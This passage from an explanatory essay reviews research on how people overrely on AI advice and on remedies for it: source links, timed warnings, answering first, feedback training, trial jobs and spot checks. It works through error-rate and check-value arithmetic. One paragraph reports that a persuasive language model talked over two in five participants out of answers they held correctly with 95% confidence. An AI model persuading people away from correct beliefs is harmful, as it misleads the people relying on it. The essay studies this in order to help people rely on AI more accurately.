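Rejecting answers at random leaves the client with 12 fewer correct answers, but it would look like progress if a researcher counted only the wrong answers that clients accepted.

Some common remedies seem to reduce reliance on a model without making that reliance much more accurate. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three of them on 400 people, who answered logic questions or estimated quantities in pictures and then saw a language model's advice. The advice came with a disclaimer, had its uncertain parts highlighted, or only implied the answer. All three changes reduced overreliance, but they generally failed to help people rely on the model when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. In some cases people became more confident after making the wrong choice. The plain,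 neutral presentation of AI described earlier may have a similar drawback, because it lowered expectations overall.

Remedies that give people something to check look more promising. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, whereas links to sources made them more likely to accept right suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that referred to specific evidence in a question increased appropriate switching between the person's answer and the AI's by 12%. A link to a supermarket's website helps the owner in the same way if the owner opens it.

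The timing of a warning also matters. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested explanations of why an AI's recommendation might be wrong. When people saw these only when their trust was high, overreliance fell by 10 to 23% and the accuracy of their final decisions rose by 8 to 20%. When people saw them every time, the benefits were smaller, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than with no explanations. People may have stopped reading the explanations, as they do with most warnings that appear constantly.

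### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think when they might otherwise just accept a suggestion. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice. People liked the most effective designs least, so a company that sells AI may hesitate to add them.

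*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways to make people examine an AI's plan for a piece of writing. People who considered the plan's assumptions missed fewer errors than people who considered what-if questions, but the difference was small and no other comparison was significant.

Answering first does not protect people from a persuasive model. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone answered before getting advice. The last discussion in the third experiment was about a question each participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The language model still persuaded more than two in five of those who received no feedback to abandon the right answer.

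The method also works better for questions than for commissioned work, because the owner of the food company has no market report of their own to compare with the model's. But before opening the report, the owner can write down a few facts they already know, such as the names of some competitors and the price of a carton they bought in Warsaw. If the report leaves out one of those competitors, the owner has reason to suspect that it has missed others.

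### Accuracy figures, training and pay

Telling people how accurate a system is overall can correct their general level of trust. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers described as more accurate. But a client who knows that a model is right 80% of the time still does not know which answers are wrong. If the client's own answers are right only 40% of the time and they cannot spot the model's mistakes, they do best by accepting every answer, including the wrong ones.

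Such figures may not remove a double standard either. In one experiment, Longoni and colleagues told participants that, on average, 35 to 40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate, but participants still drew stronger conclusions from an algorithm's failure than from a person's (d = 0.55).

General knowledge of AI seems to help less than one might hope. The same participants took a 16-question test about AI and algorithms, and high scorers generalised from the algorithm's failure about as much as low scorers. Ryser and colleagues recommend teaching people how language models work and where they fail, but they did not test whether this changes behaviour. Training can even increase errors. The consultants who received a short introduction to prompts made more mistakes on the brand strategy case than those who had GPT-4 alone.

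Practice with immediate feedback has better support. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, it made people much warier of a misleading model. A company could train its staff this way by having them judge 20 old reports with known errors and telling them after each one what they missed.

Paying people for accuracy has mixed effects. In all the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants could earn more by choosing the better forecaster, and many still chose the worse one. The second study tried three payment rules, and the aversion to the model persisted under all of them. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, people rejected wrong advice about twice as often when they received payment and immediate feedback together, so we cannot tell how much the money contributed. Payment gives people a reason to look harder, but it cannot help much if they do not know what a mistake looks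 like.

### Trial jobs

A client can get feedback by starting with jobs whose results are easy to check, much as companies learned to run pilot projects before signing large outsourcing contracts. Suppose a model completes 30 trial jobs without an error. If its true error rate were 10%, the chance of 30 clean results would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. The client can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%, but cannot rule out a rate of 8%.

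| Trial jobs completed without an error | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

When a trial produces no errors, dividing three by the number of jobs gives a rough upper limit on the error rate for all but the smallest trials. This limit is not a best guess, because a model with an error rate of 1% would complete 30 jobs without an error about 74% of the time.

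The calculation assumes that the client would notice every error. If the client's checks catch only 80% of errors, the true error rate could be as high as about 12% even after 30 jobs in which the client found none. The calculation also applies only to jobs of the same kind, done by the same version of the model. Thirty good translations of product labels are almost no evidence that the model can estimate the size of the Polish market.

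Few clients could run such a trial with a freelance analyst, because 30 reports at €1,500 each would cost €45,000. A model could write them for far less, but somebody would still have to check them all, and the checking would probably cost more than having the model write them.

### Spot checks

Trials cannot catch the errors in the next job, so the client also has to decide how much of that job to check. Checking an item is worth the chance that it contains an error, times the chance of catching the error, times the loss the error would cause. Suppose 10% of items contain an error, a check catches 80% of errors, and each uncaught error costs $500. A check then saves money on average if it costs less than 0.10 × 0.80 × $500, or $40.

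This assumes that errors cost nothing to fix once found. If each correction costs $100, catching an error saves only $400 and the check is worth $32. The value also depends heavily on the error rate. If corrections are free, the check is worth $8 at a 2% error rate and $120 at 30%. The client should therefore concentrate on the items most likely to be wrong, or most harmful if they are, which is where an accurate confidence label would help most.

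A few random checks are still useful because they can reveal problems the client did not expect. If 10 of the 100 prices in a report are wrong, a client who looks up 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. Finding one is a good reason to check more.

The same arithmetic can justify hiring a person to check the model's work. Suppose a failed launch in Poland would cost the company $100,000, there is a 10% chance that the model has wrongly recommended it, and an experienced analyst would catch such a mistake only 30% of the time. Her review would be worth $3,000 to the owner, which could easily be more than she charges for a day's work.
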